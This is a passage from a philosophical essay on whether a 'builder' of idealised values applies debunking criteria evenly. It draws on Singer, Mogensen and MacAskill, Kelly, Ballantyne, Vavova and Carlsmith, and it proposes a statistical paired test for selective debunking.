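Vavova shares Kahane's view that nobody can use evolutionary debunking against some values while sparing others. Cosker-Rowland disagrees, arguing first that Tersman sets debunkers too high a burden of proof. Tersman requires them to show either that no debunking explanation of their own intuitions is available or that a better explanation exists. Cosker-Rowland objects that someone can invent a discrediting story about almost any belief, so debunkers need only show that there is no good reason to accept such a story about the beliefs they keep.

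This rule is fair if it protects Ruth's values as well as Omar's, but it also rewards people for not investigating. A builder who never looks into Omar's childhood will have no good reason to think that it explains his concern for strangers. The rule is therefore safe only if someone has looked equally hard for such explanations of Ruth's values and Omar's.

Cosker-Rowland uses the example of internalism about reasons to show that targeted debunking is possible. On this view, you have a reason to do something only if it serves some desire or aim of yours. If you don't enjoy classical music, and going to a concert would serve no other purpose of yours, you have no reason to go. One argument for internalism is an analogy with belief. What you have reason to believe depends on what you already believe, so what you have reason to do should depend on what you already want.

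It is hard to see how finding this analogy convincing would have helped anyone's ancestors have more children. Evolution also would not obviously favour the belief that people have reason to pursue whatever they desire, since many desires do nothing for survival or reproduction. Cosker-Rowland mentions the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of Gauguin, who neglects his family to paint. Internalists can therefore use evolution to challenge the belief that people have special duties to their families regardless of what they want, without undermining their own view.

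Cosker-Rowland's second example is a problem for Singer, because it supports the kind of intuition his opponents rely on. If evolution would not make people care about strangers for their own sake, it does not explain the intuition that there is a strong reason not to kill an innocent stranger, even apart from the consequences. This intuition is then exempt from debunking for the same reason as Sidgwick's axiom. Cosker-Rowland concludes that targeted debunking is possible, but that its best-known examples seem to fail.

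The man on the footbridge is also a stranger, so Singer's argument requires that evolution made people unwilling to push strangers without making them care about strangers. He could say that natural selection is imprecise, and that a feeling that stopped our ancestors from attacking their own group now responds to anyone. But then concern for family could have spread to strangers in the same way, and Singer could no longer exempt impartial concern from debunking.

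Alternatively, he could say that people evolved to avoid attacking strangers because strangers might take revenge. A practical danger would then have left us with a feeling that the act is simply wrong. But the practical benefits of trade might equally have left us with a feeling that strangers simply matter. Either way, he has to explain why evolution would work like this for one intuition and not the other.

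Cosker-Rowland thinks debunking may work better against narrower targets, such as the belief that breaking a promise is wrong in itself. Communities that can make agreements and divide up work are more likely to survive, and people keep their agreements more reliably if they hold this belief. Evolution would therefore favour the belief whether or not it is true.

This would affect Ruth, because she promised her mother she would look after the grave. The builder marked her duties to the dead "No" on the evolution criterion, but could now argue for "Yes". That change would be fair only if the builder also applied it to promises they approve of, including any promise Omar has made to a charity.

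### Losing less than one's rivals

Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, offer a different defence of using debunking to support utilitarianism. They grant for the sake of argument that evolution undermines the belief that pain is bad, but reply that a debunking argument should lower people's confidence in a belief without ever lowering it to zero, because new evidence might always turn up and the argument itself might be unsound.

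Mogensen and MacAskill assume that people who then have to act while unsure which moral theory is true should score each option under each theory, and weight the scores by how confident they are in that theory. Suppose a villain makes someone choose between electrocuting one person and letting the villain electrocute two others. Under utilitarianism, electrocuting the one scores 25 and refusing scores 5. Under a theory based on rights, the scores are reversed. If pain is neither good nor bad, both options score 15 under either theory.

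| Confidence in the two theories | Confidence that pain is bad | Electrocute one | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights 70%, utilitarianism 30% | 100% | 11 | 19 |
| Rights 30%, utilitarianism 70% | 99% | 18.96 | 11.04 |
| Rights 30%, utilitarianism 70% | 30% | 16.2 | 13.8 |

An argument against rights moves the person from the first row to the second, which changes what they should do. An argument against the badness of pain moves them from the second row to the third, where they should still choose the same option, because the gap between the options in both rows is 8 times the probability that pain is bad. Doubting that pain is bad shrinks this gap but cannot reverse it.

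Mogensen and MacAskill acknowledge an exception. A theory of rights might forbid electrocuting people without their consent even if it did them no harm. They suppose that, if pain doesn't matter, refusing scores 20 under this theory and electrocuting scores 10. The person deciding should still electrocute one person if they are 30% confident that pain is bad, but refuse if they are only 10% confident. With these numbers, the answer changes at 3/11, or about 27%. Doubts about pain can therefore matter a good deal when a theory forbids some acts regardless of harm.

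Mogensen and MacAskill also answer the worry that debunking would make strange views more credible, such as the view that pain is good, since evolution would never have encouraged it. They reply that this view had almost no plausibility to begin with. Someone who loses confidence that pain is bad should mostly move towards thinking it is neutral, because that is the simpler hypothesis. They compare this with our confidence that having an odd number of hairs on one's left shin is neither good nor bad.

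They then consider what happens if Kahane is right that utilitarianism is itself an extension of evolved concerns. In their view, rival theories stay closer to those concerns, so debunking should weaken them more. Suppose someone starts with 70% confidence in the theory of rights and 30% in utilitarianism. Debunking reduces these to 14% and 20%, and the remaining 66% goes to the view that nothing matters. Since that view favours no option over another, utilitarianism now outweighs the theory of rights in the person's decision, even though they are less confident in utilitarianism than before.

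These percentages are only an illustration, and the argument depends on whether debunking should weaken utilitarianism's rivals more. Mogensen and MacAskill say this seems plausible. But if utilitarianism rests entirely on evolved family concern plus one further step of reasoning, it inherits all the doubt about family concern, and the further step might also be mistaken. Utilitarianism loses less than its rivals only if it has some support that evolution did not supply. Singer and Kahane's original disagreement was over whether it has such support.

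Their approach would let a builder reduce a value's weight according to how strongly its origin counts against it, rather than keep or discard the value entirely. If the builder did this evenly, values with the same kind of origin would lose the same amount of weight. Omar's concern for strangers might lose less weight than Ruth's loyalty to her brother, but it would probably lose some.

The utilitarians' record is therefore mixed. They judge family loyalty and impartial concern differently because they think the two have different origins. That would justify the different verdicts if their biology is right, although their critics doubt that it protects impartial concern. Their case for keeping the belief that pain is bad is weaker. Mogensen and MacAskill cite Ben Bramble and François Jaquet, who argue that evolution does not debunk common beliefs about well-being. Unless an argument like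 theirs works, utilitarians who keep the belief about pain are applying their criterion unevenly. Singer's appeal to Christian upbringing, as he presented it, was also uneven.

### Preferences formed under constraint

Philosophers and development economists also discount some preferences because of the conditions in which people formed them. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. When people stop wanting something because they cannot have it, philosophers call their new preference adaptive.

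Suppose Meera grew up in a village with no secondary school for girls, and says she never wanted to study. A planner who accepts this will not build a school, even though the lack of one produced her preference. So there is good reason to discount what she says.

The criterion covers any preference shaped by a lack of options, including many formed outside villages without schools. Daniel, for example, is a lawyer at a firm that dismisses anyone who takes long leave, and he says he never wanted to spend much time with his children. If the planner discounts Meera's preference but accepts Daniel's without asking about his firm, the reason may be that Daniel's life resembles the planner's own.

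A theorist may also call a choice adaptive merely because they dislike it. Meera's sister covers her hair because her neighbours would shun her if she didn't. She would like them to change, but she needs their help and has decided that covering her hair is worth it. She has made a sensible choice from poor options, and nothing has distorted what she wants. Another woman goes bareheaded because she would lose her job if she covered her hair. Both women are under pressure, so a theorist who calls only the first woman's choice adaptive is responding to the headscarf.

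The theorist could reply by discounting a preference only if it formed under bad conditions and also conflicts with something people need to live well, such as health or a basic education. This would discount Meera's indifference to school and leave both women's choices about their hair alone. But the added requirement concerns what the preference is for, not where it came from, so the theorist should defend it openly as a view about the good life, as the builder should with a published list of excluded values.

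Two such preferences can have different origins. If a school opens and Meera soon wants to attend, the lack of a school was probably what held her back. If Daniel's firm starts to offer generous leave and he still doesn't want it, the firm's old policy was probably not the reason. The criterion itself favours neither of them. To show that a particular theorist has used it selectively, a critic would need that theorist's verdicts on a matched pair, such as the two women. Without those verdicts, it is unclear whether the theorist applied the criterion unevenly or the preferences really differed in origin.

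### Choices corrected for bias

Behavioural economists study how people's choices depart from what standard economic theory predicts. Some use their findings to recommend policies that steer people towards what they would choose if they made no mistakes, which requires the economists to decide which choices are mistakes.

Suppose customers in a cafeteria usually take cake when cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when fruit is at the front. An economist decides that the position of the food should not affect what people eat, treats the choice of cake as a bias, and recommends putting the fruit first. The economist rejects the choice of cake because it depends on something irrelevant, but keeps the choice of fruit, which depends on the same thing. As with Frank's beliefs about dogs and farm animals, the inconsistency alone does not show which choice to correct.

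The usual defence is that the economist judges people by their own standards. Perhaps many customers say they want to eat better, and they regret the cake afterwards. That would be a real difference between the two choices, and it wouldn't depend on what the economist likes to eat.

The economist still has to apply the same criterion to what the customers say. They may say they want to eat better because it is the respectable answer, or because they have just eaten a large lunch. If the wording or timing of the question affects their answers as easily as the position of the food affects their choices, the economist has replaced one unstable preference with another. Some customers may have no settled preference. They want cake when they see it and wish they were thinner when they get home, much as Ruth wants different things on the motorway and at the graveside. An economist who counts only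 the wish they have at home is choosing for them and should be able to defend that choice.

Pensions provide a more closely matched pair. One worker never joins her company's scheme because joining requires filling in a form. Another stays in hers because her employer enrolled her automatically and leaving requires a form. Inertia explains both outcomes equally well, but an economist who wants people to save more may call it a bias only in the first case. If the economist objects that the first worker may retire poor, the objection is to the result of her inertia. Inertia has served the second worker well only if she needs to save, and she may instead need the money to pay off debts or feed young children.

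If both workers say they would rather be saving, whenever and however they are asked, the economist has good reason to treat them differently. If nobody has asked the second worker, the economist doesn't have that reason yet. These examples show how an economist could favour their own values, but they don't show that economists generally do. As with adaptive preferences, the criterion alone doesn't show whether economists apply it unevenly or whether the preferences really differ in origin. Finding out would require checking whether economists look for inertia as carefully among savers as among people who don't save.

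## Can uneven debunking be justified?

A builder who treats Ruth's values more harshly than Omar's might admit this and argue that equal treatment would be a mistake, either because there are better grounds for Omar's values or because people who think like Ruth are more often biased. Philosophers have defended people who examine evidence more closely when they dislike it, and have asked when it is reasonable to dismiss an opponent as biased. Their arguments justify some differences in treatment, but not enough to defend everything this builder does.

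### Looking harder at what one doubts

In the experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed set of research. One might expect this to bring them closer together, but they moved further apart. Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, asks whether people who respond like this are being unreasonable. (He is not the Kelly who wrote about disgust.)

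A dogmatist who believes that the death penalty deters murder infers that any evidence to the contrary must be misleading, and ignores it. If he consults two equally reliable experts who disagree, he will side with whichever one he visits first, perhaps because that office was closer to his home. Kelly thinks that the order in which people encounter evidence should not affect their beliefs in this way.

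This also limits how far prior beliefs can excuse a reader. The woman who was 90% confident in a job-training scheme had some reason to trust a favourable study more than an unfavourable one. But if she reads one of each, they cancel out and she remains 90% confident, whichever she read first. Her prior belief does not excuse ignoring the unfavourable study, which would leave her almost 99% confident.

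The people in the death-penalty experiment spent more effort on the unwelcome studies, and their criticisms were largely fair, so they were not dogmatists. Kelly explains the difference between dogmatism and closer scrutiny with two versions of a story in which Socrates gives his friend Cebes an argument that people have immortal souls, which Cebes doesn't believe. In one version, Cebes says that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. In the other, his disbelief makes him read more carefully, and he finds a word that changes its meaning halfway through. He would have missed the mistake if he had agreed with the conclusion, but it is real, and his objection is as good as if a believer had made it.

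Scientists do something similar when they work harder to explain results that conflict with their theory than results that fit it. How long to spend on an argument is also partly a practical question, because time is limited. So a builder who doubts Ruth's duties to the dead may reasonably spend longer on her childhood. The builder might learn that Ruth's mother used to say her grandmother's ghost would be angry if nobody tended the grave, which would be a real discovery regardless of why the builder went looking.

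Such discoveries cause trouble when they accumulate. In one of Kelly's examples, a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour without it. Someone who believes in deterrence takes this as support and looks no further. A doubter looks for another explanation, and may find a good one. Kelly argues that how strongly a fact supports a theory depends partly on which rival explanations a person knows about, so both may be responding correctly to what they know. After years of this, however, the believer will know many weaknesses in the case against deterrence and few in the case for it.

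Kelly calls the result a biased sample of the evidence. He compares it to having a friend who passes on every unflattering story about a man called Leopold and none of the flattering ones. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you find out what your friend has been doing, and then you should reconsider. Similarly, people who know that they look harder at unwelcome evidence should be less confident of the beliefs this habit has protected.

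A builder can make this correction with numbers. Suppose that half of all values have a bad origin, that a thorough search finds 80% of bad origins and a quick one finds 30%, and that neither search raises false alarms. If a thorough search of Ruth's history finds nothing, the chance that her value has a bad origin falls from 50% to 17%. If a quick search of Omar's finds nothing, the chance falls only to 41%. A builder who writes "No" in both cases has treated the quick search as enough to clear Omar's value. The builder may search unevenly, but must then either search Omar's history thoroughly too or keep treating his value as having a 41% chance of a bad origin.

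Kelly ends by discussing beliefs that people learn from their parents as children and later come to hold for better reasons. The childhood reasons can still matter, because someone who has believed a thing since childhood has also been collecting evidence as a believer, so the better reasons may be a biased sample. Omar therefore deserves less credit for his year of reading arguments against his view, because he already held that view when he read them. Ruth deserves less credit for her thinking in the car for the same reason, and the problem also applies to the builder, who grew up with values too.

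The builder may still have a good argument for Omar's value and know of none for Ruth's. That argument gives the builder a reason to care about strangers, but the debunking argument concerns what Omar's belief is based on. If Omar has never heard the builder's argument, his belief isn't based on it. An idealised Omar might hear it, since idealisation includes learning more, but then an idealised Ruth must hear the best case for duties to the dead, from someone who believes it. If he then keeps his view and she gives up hers, the builder has a reason to treat them differently.

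### Calling the other side biased

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick were colleagues who argued about politics at length, patiently, without ever settling anything. Putnam concluded that Nozick had a set of emotions and judgements that kept him from seeing certain things. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks what could justify a conclusion like Putnam's. He examines four ways of arguing that an opponent is biased:

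- **Dogmatic dismissal.** My view is right, so my opponent's is wrong. She has the evidence and the ability to get it right, and she has not merely slipped, so she must be biased.
- **Unresponsiveness to compelling evidence.** The evidence permits only one reasonable view. My opponent has that evidence and still rejects the view, and bias is the best explanation.
- **Attribution of a biasing factor.** Some factor tends to distort judgement on this question. It applies to my opponent, and I know of nothing that offsets it.
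- **Self-exculpation.** One of us has made a mistake because of bias, and I am not biased.

Dogmatic dismissal can be used against anyone. People who have reasons for a belief can use those reasons to conclude that everyone who disagrees is wrong, including people they know to be better informed, so they would never have to change their minds. Ruth could use the same method to show that the builder is biased about the dead.

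The argument from compelling evidence can be a good one. Ballantyne takes an example from Peter van Inwagen, who says that members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space and reject them anyway. A builder might use this argument against a man who still believes a rumour about crime among newcomers after reading the police records. But few disputes offer evidence that strong, and there is none like it to show Ruth.

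Ballantyne illustrates the biasing factor with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. You are at a music contest for high-school students, convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat says the opposite, and you then find out that he is Aksel's father.

You can obviously discount his opinion, but Christensen says that your reason for doing so has to be independent of the reasoning that led you to your own view. The tendency of fathers to overrate their sons is independent, because you could have known about it before anyone played. If you instead reason that the man must be biased because he prefers Aksel and Aksel was worse, that is dogmatic dismissal again.

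The builder broke this requirement by distrusting Ruth's upbringing only because it taught her duties to the dead. The requirement does allow a builder to argue that children tend to believe their parents whether or not their parents are right, if the builder has evidence for this.

An independent reason for discounting someone's judgement can still be applied unevenly. Suppose Kirsten's mother is also there and agrees with you that Kirsten was better. Parents overrate daughters as well as sons, so if you discount the father's opinion but count the mother's as support, you are applying a good reason selectively. A builder does the same by holding a childhood origin against Ruth while overlooking the influence of Omar's church.

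Ballantyne imagines that Aksel's father is also a professional contest judge, specially trained not to favour his own students. You can then no longer assume that he is biased. The argument has a clause about offsetting factors to handle such cases, but anyone can satisfy it by never looking for one. Ballantyne suggests also requiring an adequate search for such factors. He doubts that people usually carry one out, because they expect those who disagree with them to be biased and look for evidence of bias.

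He also doubts how well people use this argument once they know the psychology. Their ideas about what distorts judgement may be wrong, and experiments show that they sometimes overestimate how biased others are. They also tend to explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better. When a cyclist crashes, onlookers think he is reckless, though he may have been late for an appointment. A builder might take Ruth's short answers about the grave as defensiveness when she has just come off a night shift. If a distorting factor also applies to the person making the accusation, it counts against both sides.

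Self-exculpation is a weaker justification. The philosopher Richard Fumerton uses it when he says he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and so a more neutral view of many philosophical and political questions. He may be right about himself, but the blind spot experiments suggest that most people would say much the same whether or not they were biased, so feeling unbiased is poor evidence of being unbiased.

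Ballantyne compares this with a pilot, Earhart, flying a small plane above 10,000 feet. She knows that thin air can damage people's reasoning without their noticing. Her fuel calculation looks right to her, but it would even if it were wrong. Checking it again will not help, so she needs an oxygen detector. The physiologist J. S. Haldane, who had himself shut in a low-pressure chamber to study the effect, wrote that he had always felt sure he was sane and realised only afterwards that he could not have been.

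A builder who wants to claim fairness needs a substitute for the detector, and effort alone is not enough. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first judgement, but Ballantyne reports their warning that the harder people try this, the more they may convince themselves they were right. He suggests that people who cannot trust their own judgement on a question should sometimes leave it to others.

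A builder can still discount Aksel's father. The evidence about fathers is good, and the builder can ask whether he has any special training. But a builder who meets those conditions and also applies the result to Kirsten's mother is no longer treating the two sides unevenly.

### What may a builder take for granted?

Under Christensen's requirement, the builder must set aside the view in dispute. People dispute most moral views, so the builder might have nothing left to reason from. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, argues that nobody can find evidence of moral error from a standpoint with no moral content.

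She criticises the argument that evolution makes all our moral beliefs likely to be mistaken. Evolution favours beliefs that help people survive and reproduce, but this is no reason for worry if those beliefs are also true. Evolution shaped our beliefs about cliffs and tigers, and most of them are right. The debunker therefore needs to claim that the true moral beliefs differ from the useful ones, and has to know something about what is right to know that. For instance, someone who says that suspicion of people who look different was once useful but is wrong is already making a moral judgement.

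Vavova compares the debunker's position to being shown two sealed boxes and asked how likely it is that they contain the same sort of thing. If you know nothing about what is inside, you can't say. Knowing something purely formal, such as that morality concerns right and wrong, isn't enough.

The debunker therefore cannot show that evolution distorted our moral beliefs without assuming something substantive about morality. But if we may assume even that pain is bad, then at least one moral belief that evolution gave us is true, and we can use it to correct the others.

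One might object that people can recognise a bad method without knowing the right answer. Suppose you try to find out who the nineteenth American president was by drawing from a hat containing the names of all 45. You know the name you draw will probably be wrong, even though you know nothing about the nineteenth president. Vavova replies that you do know something relevant, because you know the draw has no connection with who held the office. The debunker would have to show that evolution is similarly unconnected with moral truth, which again requires moral assumptions.

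If builders may rely on their own morality because nobody is neutral, each can exempt from debunking whatever they believed at the start. One builder could argue that strangers' suffering matters, that Omar's church taught him so, and that his church was therefore a reliable teacher. A builder who agreed with Ruth could argue in the same way that the dead have claims on us, that her mother taught her so, and that her mother was therefore a reliable teacher. Vavova admits that even the assumption that pain is bad can look suspicious when the debunker has just called it into question. Relying on that assumption may seem like telling an optometrist who suspects you are colour-blind that the chair is blue and looks blue to you.

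A builder can do better by starting from what both sides accept. In Vavova's earlier paper, you disagree with three people about abortion. Anne agrees with you on other moral and political questions, Beth disagrees with you on many of them, and Clarisse, a psychopath, disagrees with you about every moral question. Anne's disagreement should worry you most, because the two of you share many views that you can use to work out who is mistaken. You and Clarisse have no such views in common. Vavova infers that the more beliefs a debunking argument calls into question, the weaker it is likely to be.

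Ruth and the builder are more like you and Anne. Both think that pain is bad, that promises normally bind, and that people should not condemn others because of a rumour. The builder may use assumptions like these, but each one should pass two checks. Ruth has to accept it too, ideally before anyone knows which values it will remove, and it must not settle the disputed question by itself. "A moral view is worse off if it depends on a false belief about the facts" passes both. "Morality is impartial at bottom" fails both, even if most people would agree with it, because Ruth doesn't accept it and it would settle the question whatever her history was.

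The lack of a neutral standpoint can therefore excuse letting moral assumptions influence the choice of criteria, but it does not justify applying those criteria strictly to Ruth and leniently to Omar. The excuse is weakest when the builder is judging a single value, because the builder can then rely on all the other values they share with the subject.

Vavova's earlier paper also bears on values whose origin nobody knows. She distinguishes a rule that beliefs are innocent until proven guilty from one that they are guilty until proven innocent. Under the second rule, people could not even trust their senses, because they can check their eyes against their ears but can't check all their senses without relying on one of them. This favours keeping a value until someone finds a real reason to suspect it. Leia, in Isserow's example, had such a reason because she knew she might have taken the drug,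 whereas not knowing how Omar came to care about strangers is no reason to suspect that value.

### Judging people by their own standards

A builder might try to avoid relying on their own standards. Suppose Ruth thinks it sensible to trust what her parents taught her, while Omar thinks nobody should keep a belief they absorbed as a child. The builder could apply a single rule to both and discard a value only if its holder would see its origin as a reason to reject it. Ruth would then keep her duties to the dead, and Omar would lose the concern for strangers he learned in church.

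Reaching different verdicts on the two values is not selective debunking, even though both come from childhood. The builder only needs to add an entry to the origin profile recording whether the holder's own standards count against such an origin. A clerk could still apply the rule without knowing what either value was about. Omar may complain that he loses more than Ruth because he is stricter with himself. His complaint gives the builder some reason to ask whether to use people's present standards or those they would reach after reflection.

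Carlsmith (2021) examines the view behind this approach in *On the limits of idealized values*, which is that something is valuable relative to a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. He gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject that passion if she knew it really came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. So the origin of her value counts against it by her own standards.

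It is hard to say which idealised version of Betty has authority over her. Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose one goal is to make paperclips. If its programmers wrote that goal in a particular place in its design, they could make the robot cleverer and then check that the goal was still there. People's values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits, so a builder can't check in the same way whether a procedure has corrected Ruth or replaced her.

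Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. A committed altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel, but insight afterwards. Carlsmith asks whether her idealisation should include reading it, and there is no obvious answer.

He considers whether it might help to distrust any persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. This criterion counts against an orator who can convince people of anything, but also against love of one's family or home town, since a child raised elsewhere would have become attached to other people and another place. Ruth's loyalty to her brother would again be suspect. And if there is no independent truth about values, the builder can't defend the criterion by saying that such persuasion fails to track that truth.

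The builder could get the procedure's rules from three places, and Carlsmith thinks all of them have problems. One is a fixed standard that ignores the person's attitudes, such as giving everyone full information. But anyone who had full information would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone wrong.

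Another possible basis is the person's actual attitudes. These may not settle the matter, since Ruth may never have formed an opinion about whether upbringing counts against a belief. There may then be no fact about what her standards imply, which philosophers call indeterminacy. Even if she has an opinion, it is unclear why it should have so much authority. She might casually remark that people shouldn't believe things just because their mothers did, but it would be odd if that released her from duties she has kept for twenty years.

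The last is the attitudes she would have after idealisation. This is circular, because the builder has to idealise her to find out how she would want to be idealised. Suppose that one version of Ruth spends five years among sceptical philosophers and comes to distrust everything she learned as a child, while another spends five years among people who tend their families' graves and comes to trust it more. Each may approve of the process that produced her, so asking them will not settle which process was right.

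Criteria can therefore differ between people without favouritism if each person is judged by their own standards. But someone still has to choose when those standards give no answer, conflict, or depend on the procedure. Carlsmith concludes that people have to make such choices themselves and can't leave them to their hypothetical selves. If he is right, the choice between the two processes is Ruth's. A builder could describe both to her and ask her to choose. That would be slow, and her answer might depend on the description, but a builder who chooses for her can't claim to be following her standards.

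### Excluding cruel values openly

Carlsmith also mentions Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. She disapproves of the desire by her own standards, so the builder can drop it without imposing anything on her.

Now suppose that her colleague Victor has the same desire and is content with it. He acquired it as an adult, it rests on no false belief, and it gives him calm satisfaction. If the builder applies the criteria about evolution, emotion and upbringing evenly, none of them will remove this desire. More reflection may not remove it either. Carlsmith accepts that we can imagine ideally coherent agents who want as much suffering as possible and make no mistake by their own standards.

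The builder could keep searching Victor's past for something suspicious and would probably find it, but a similar search would turn up something suspicious about Omar too. The alternative is to openly exclude any wish to make others suffer.

The best reason to think that a builder may exclude Victor's cruelty is that it would harm his co-worker. People may refuse to help with cruelty without first showing that the cruel person is confused. This reason doesn't apply to Ruth's visits to the cemetery, which harm nobody, so excluding them would require a different and much more contentious reason.

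Excluding Victor's desire is also more honest than debunking it, because the builder admits that Victor would still want this after thinking about it properly and tells him that he won't get it. To debunk the desire, the builder has to tell Victor that he would not want this if he thought about it properly, which may be untrue.

A builder who is honest about the exclusion can no longer claim to report only what people would want on reflection. Part of the result now comes from the builder's own morality, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. The builder can reduce this problem by applying the exclusion only when deciding what to act on. The record of Victor's idealised values would still include the cruelty, so anyone could see how much the exclusion had changed. Debunking hides that change because it removes the cruelty from the record as if it had been Victor's mistake.

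A published exclusion also has to apply to everyone. Excluding "any wish for another person to suffer" covers Victor, but it also covers a woman who hopes that her daughter's murderer suffers in prison, and Omar if he hopes the same for a dictator who starved his own people. The builder could exempt them by changing the wording to "undeserved suffering", but Victor may say that his co-worker deserves it, and the builder would then need a public account of what people deserve. Victor might also claim that he only wants his co-worker's job. To reject that claim, the builder would have to investigate Victor's motives, and could easily treat them with more suspicion than Omar's.

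## How can even application be tested without knowing the right answer?

Nobody knows which values Ruth ought to keep, so an auditor can't mark the builder's verdicts right or wrong. An auditor can still compare verdicts to check whether the builder gives the same one to values with the same kind of origin. Comparing only the number of values each person loses is misleading.

### Why counting removals fails

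Suppose Ruth and Omar have 50 values each, and that 20 of hers and 10 of his meet the debunking criteria. An even-handed builder will discard all of these, removing 40% of Ruth's values and 20% of Omar's. Another builder, wanting to look fair, removes ten values from each. The removal rates are equal, but this builder has removed only half of Ruth's qualifying values and all of Omar's, so Omar has good reason to complain.

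Researchers who study discrimination face the same problem. Benchmarking, one of the two most common tests for discrimination (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, 2016), compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, such as a bank loan. If the groups differ in creditworthiness, their approval rates can differ without any bias. Researchers try to adjust for such differences, but to do so they generally have to assume that they know all the relevant facts about the applicants (*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, 2024).

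The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing results instead. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably demanded more of them before lending. If police find contraband less often when they search black drivers than when they search white drivers, they may be searching black drivers on weaker suspicion.

This outcome test can also mislead. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. The police know each driver's chance and search anyone for whom it is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test therefore suggests bias against black drivers, even though the police used the same threshold for everyone.

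The two tests can even agree and both be wrong. In another of their examples, the police search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while they search 64% of blue drivers and find it in 44%. Both tests suggest bias against red drivers. That is correct if the police search red drivers when they think the chance of contraband is at least 30%, and blue drivers when they think it is at least 35%. But if the threshold for blue drivers were 25% instead, the bias would be against blue drivers, and the same four figures could still arise, provided guilty and innocent blue drivers were easier to tell apart.

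Simoiu and colleagues developed a test that estimates the thresholds themselves. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. A builder can't use either method, because both depend on knowing which searches found contraband, and a builder who discards Ruth's duties to the dead never learns whether she had those duties.

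An auditor could compare removal rates only among values that meet the criteria. This would expose the builder who removed ten values from each person, since the rates would be 50% for Ruth and 100% for Omar. However, the builder decided which values meet the criteria, and may have done that unevenly too, so the auditor needs some values whose origins the builder did not describe.

### The paired test

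In a paired test, someone other than the builder makes up the origins. For example, Nadia spent every summer until she was twelve with her grandfather, who taught her that a promise still binds you after the person you made it to has died. She feels strongly about this, has never read an argument against it, and doesn't rely on any false belief. Petra has the same history, except that her grandfather taught her that such promises lapse. A builder who agrees with Omar will probably prefer Petra's view. An even-handed builder may keep both values or discard both. (Keeping both is not a contradiction, because they belong to different people.)

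The test has five steps:

1. Ask the builder to rate a long list of values, so that there is a record of which ones they favour.
2. Write pairs of histories that match on every debunking criterion, and attach values with opposed content.
3. Have raters who don't know the builder's views score both histories on the criteria, and drop any pair whose scores differ.
4. Give the builder all the histories in random order, so that the two members of a pair rarely appear close together.
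5. Count the pairs that get different verdicts, and note which value lost.

Suppose the tester runs 200 pairs and the builder gives different verdicts in 30 of them. In 24 of the 30, the builder discards the disfavoured value and keeps its partner. In the other six, the builder does the reverse. The 170 pairs with matching verdicts say nothing about which side the builder favours, so the calculation uses only the 30. If the builder's preferences had no effect, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 6, in either direction, would be

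2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,6)] / 2³⁰ = 2 × 768,212 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.0014,

where C(30,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 30. A builder with no preference would produce such a split about once in 700 tests.

If the pairs really match, all 30 disagreements break the rule of even application. The lopsided split is the evidence of selective debunking, because most of the errors go against values the builder rejects. An even split of 15 to 15 would suggest carelessness instead. The builder discarded the disfavoured value 18 more times than its partner, a difference equal to 9% of the 200 pairs.

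Some disagreements are noise. An interviewer may have a bad morning, and a language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. The tester can measure this noise by including pairs in which both the values and the histories are the same. If the builder gives different verdicts in 6% of those pairs, noise would account for about 12 of the 30 disagreements, or roughly six in each direction. That leaves 18, all of them against the disfavoured value.

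A small test would miss a gap of this size. With 20 pairs, the same builder would produce about three disagreements, and even if all three went against the disfavoured value, a split that lopsided would occur by chance 25% of the time. A builder who tests 20 pairs and reports no significant difference has therefore shown very little. The calculation also assumes that the disagreements are independent. If 20 of the 24 concern religion, the tester has learned how the builder treats religious values, but not much about how the builder treats other values.

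The tester can also use real histories. The builder judges Ruth's history twice, once paired with her duties to the dead and once with Omar's concern for strangers, and then does the same with Omar's history. If the builder discards the duties and keeps the concern in both cases, the histories made no difference to the verdicts. The tester has to change some details so that each value fits the history it is paired with, since visiting a grave, for example, would be unlikely to teach Ruth concern for strangers.

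Written histories can't test every criterion. The tester can invent a childhood for Petra, but can't stipulate that natural selection favoured her view of promises and not Nadia's. To test a criterion about evolution, the tester has to find existing values that raters score alike, such as gratitude and the desire for revenge, and there are fewer of these. Written histories also leave out the builder's search for an origin. To test that search, the tester could hire actors to memorise matched histories, or have a language model play the subject, and compare how many questions the builder asks each of them.

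Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments on political bias that had a similar design and more than 18,000 participants in all. Baron and Jost objected that the experiments may have measured rational updating rather than bias, as Ditto and colleagues (2019) report in their reply. A builder can't use this defence to justify distrusting Nadia's grandfather, any more than Ruth's mother, because it would assume that what he taught Nadia is false.

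Baron and Jost also complained that the experiments did not represent real political judgements, and that their design made liberals and conservatives likely to look equally biased. A paired test could have the same fault, because someone who wanted the builder to pass could write pairs about topics on which the builder has only mild opinions. It would be safer to draw the values at random from those that real subjects hold.

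### Turnabout tests

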